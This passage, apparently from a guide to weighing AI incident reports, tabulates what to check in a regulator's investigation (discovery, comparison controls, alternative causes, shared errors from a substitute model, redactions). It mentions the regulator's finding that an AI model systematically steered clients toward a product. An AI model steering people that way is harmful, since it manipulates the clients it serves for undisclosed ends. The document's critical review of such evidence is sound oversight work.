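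| Discovery | How the incident came to light and how many records anyone searched | Whether clients complained or someone searched the logs |
| Controls | Comparison rates with their counts, and when investigators chose the reference | How often comparable assistants recommended the same product |
| Alternatives tested | Each possible cause, and the test that could have ruled it out | Causes in the model and in its input, which the regulator could not separate |
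| Shared errors | Any grader, tool or transcript behind more than one finding | The substitute model used for all the tests |
| Redactions | Who could withhold material, what kind they withheld and whether any conclusion depends on it | Any records that the firm held back |

Readers could see from these entries that the regulator's finding of systematic steering is evidence about the original model only to the extent that the substitute resembles it.
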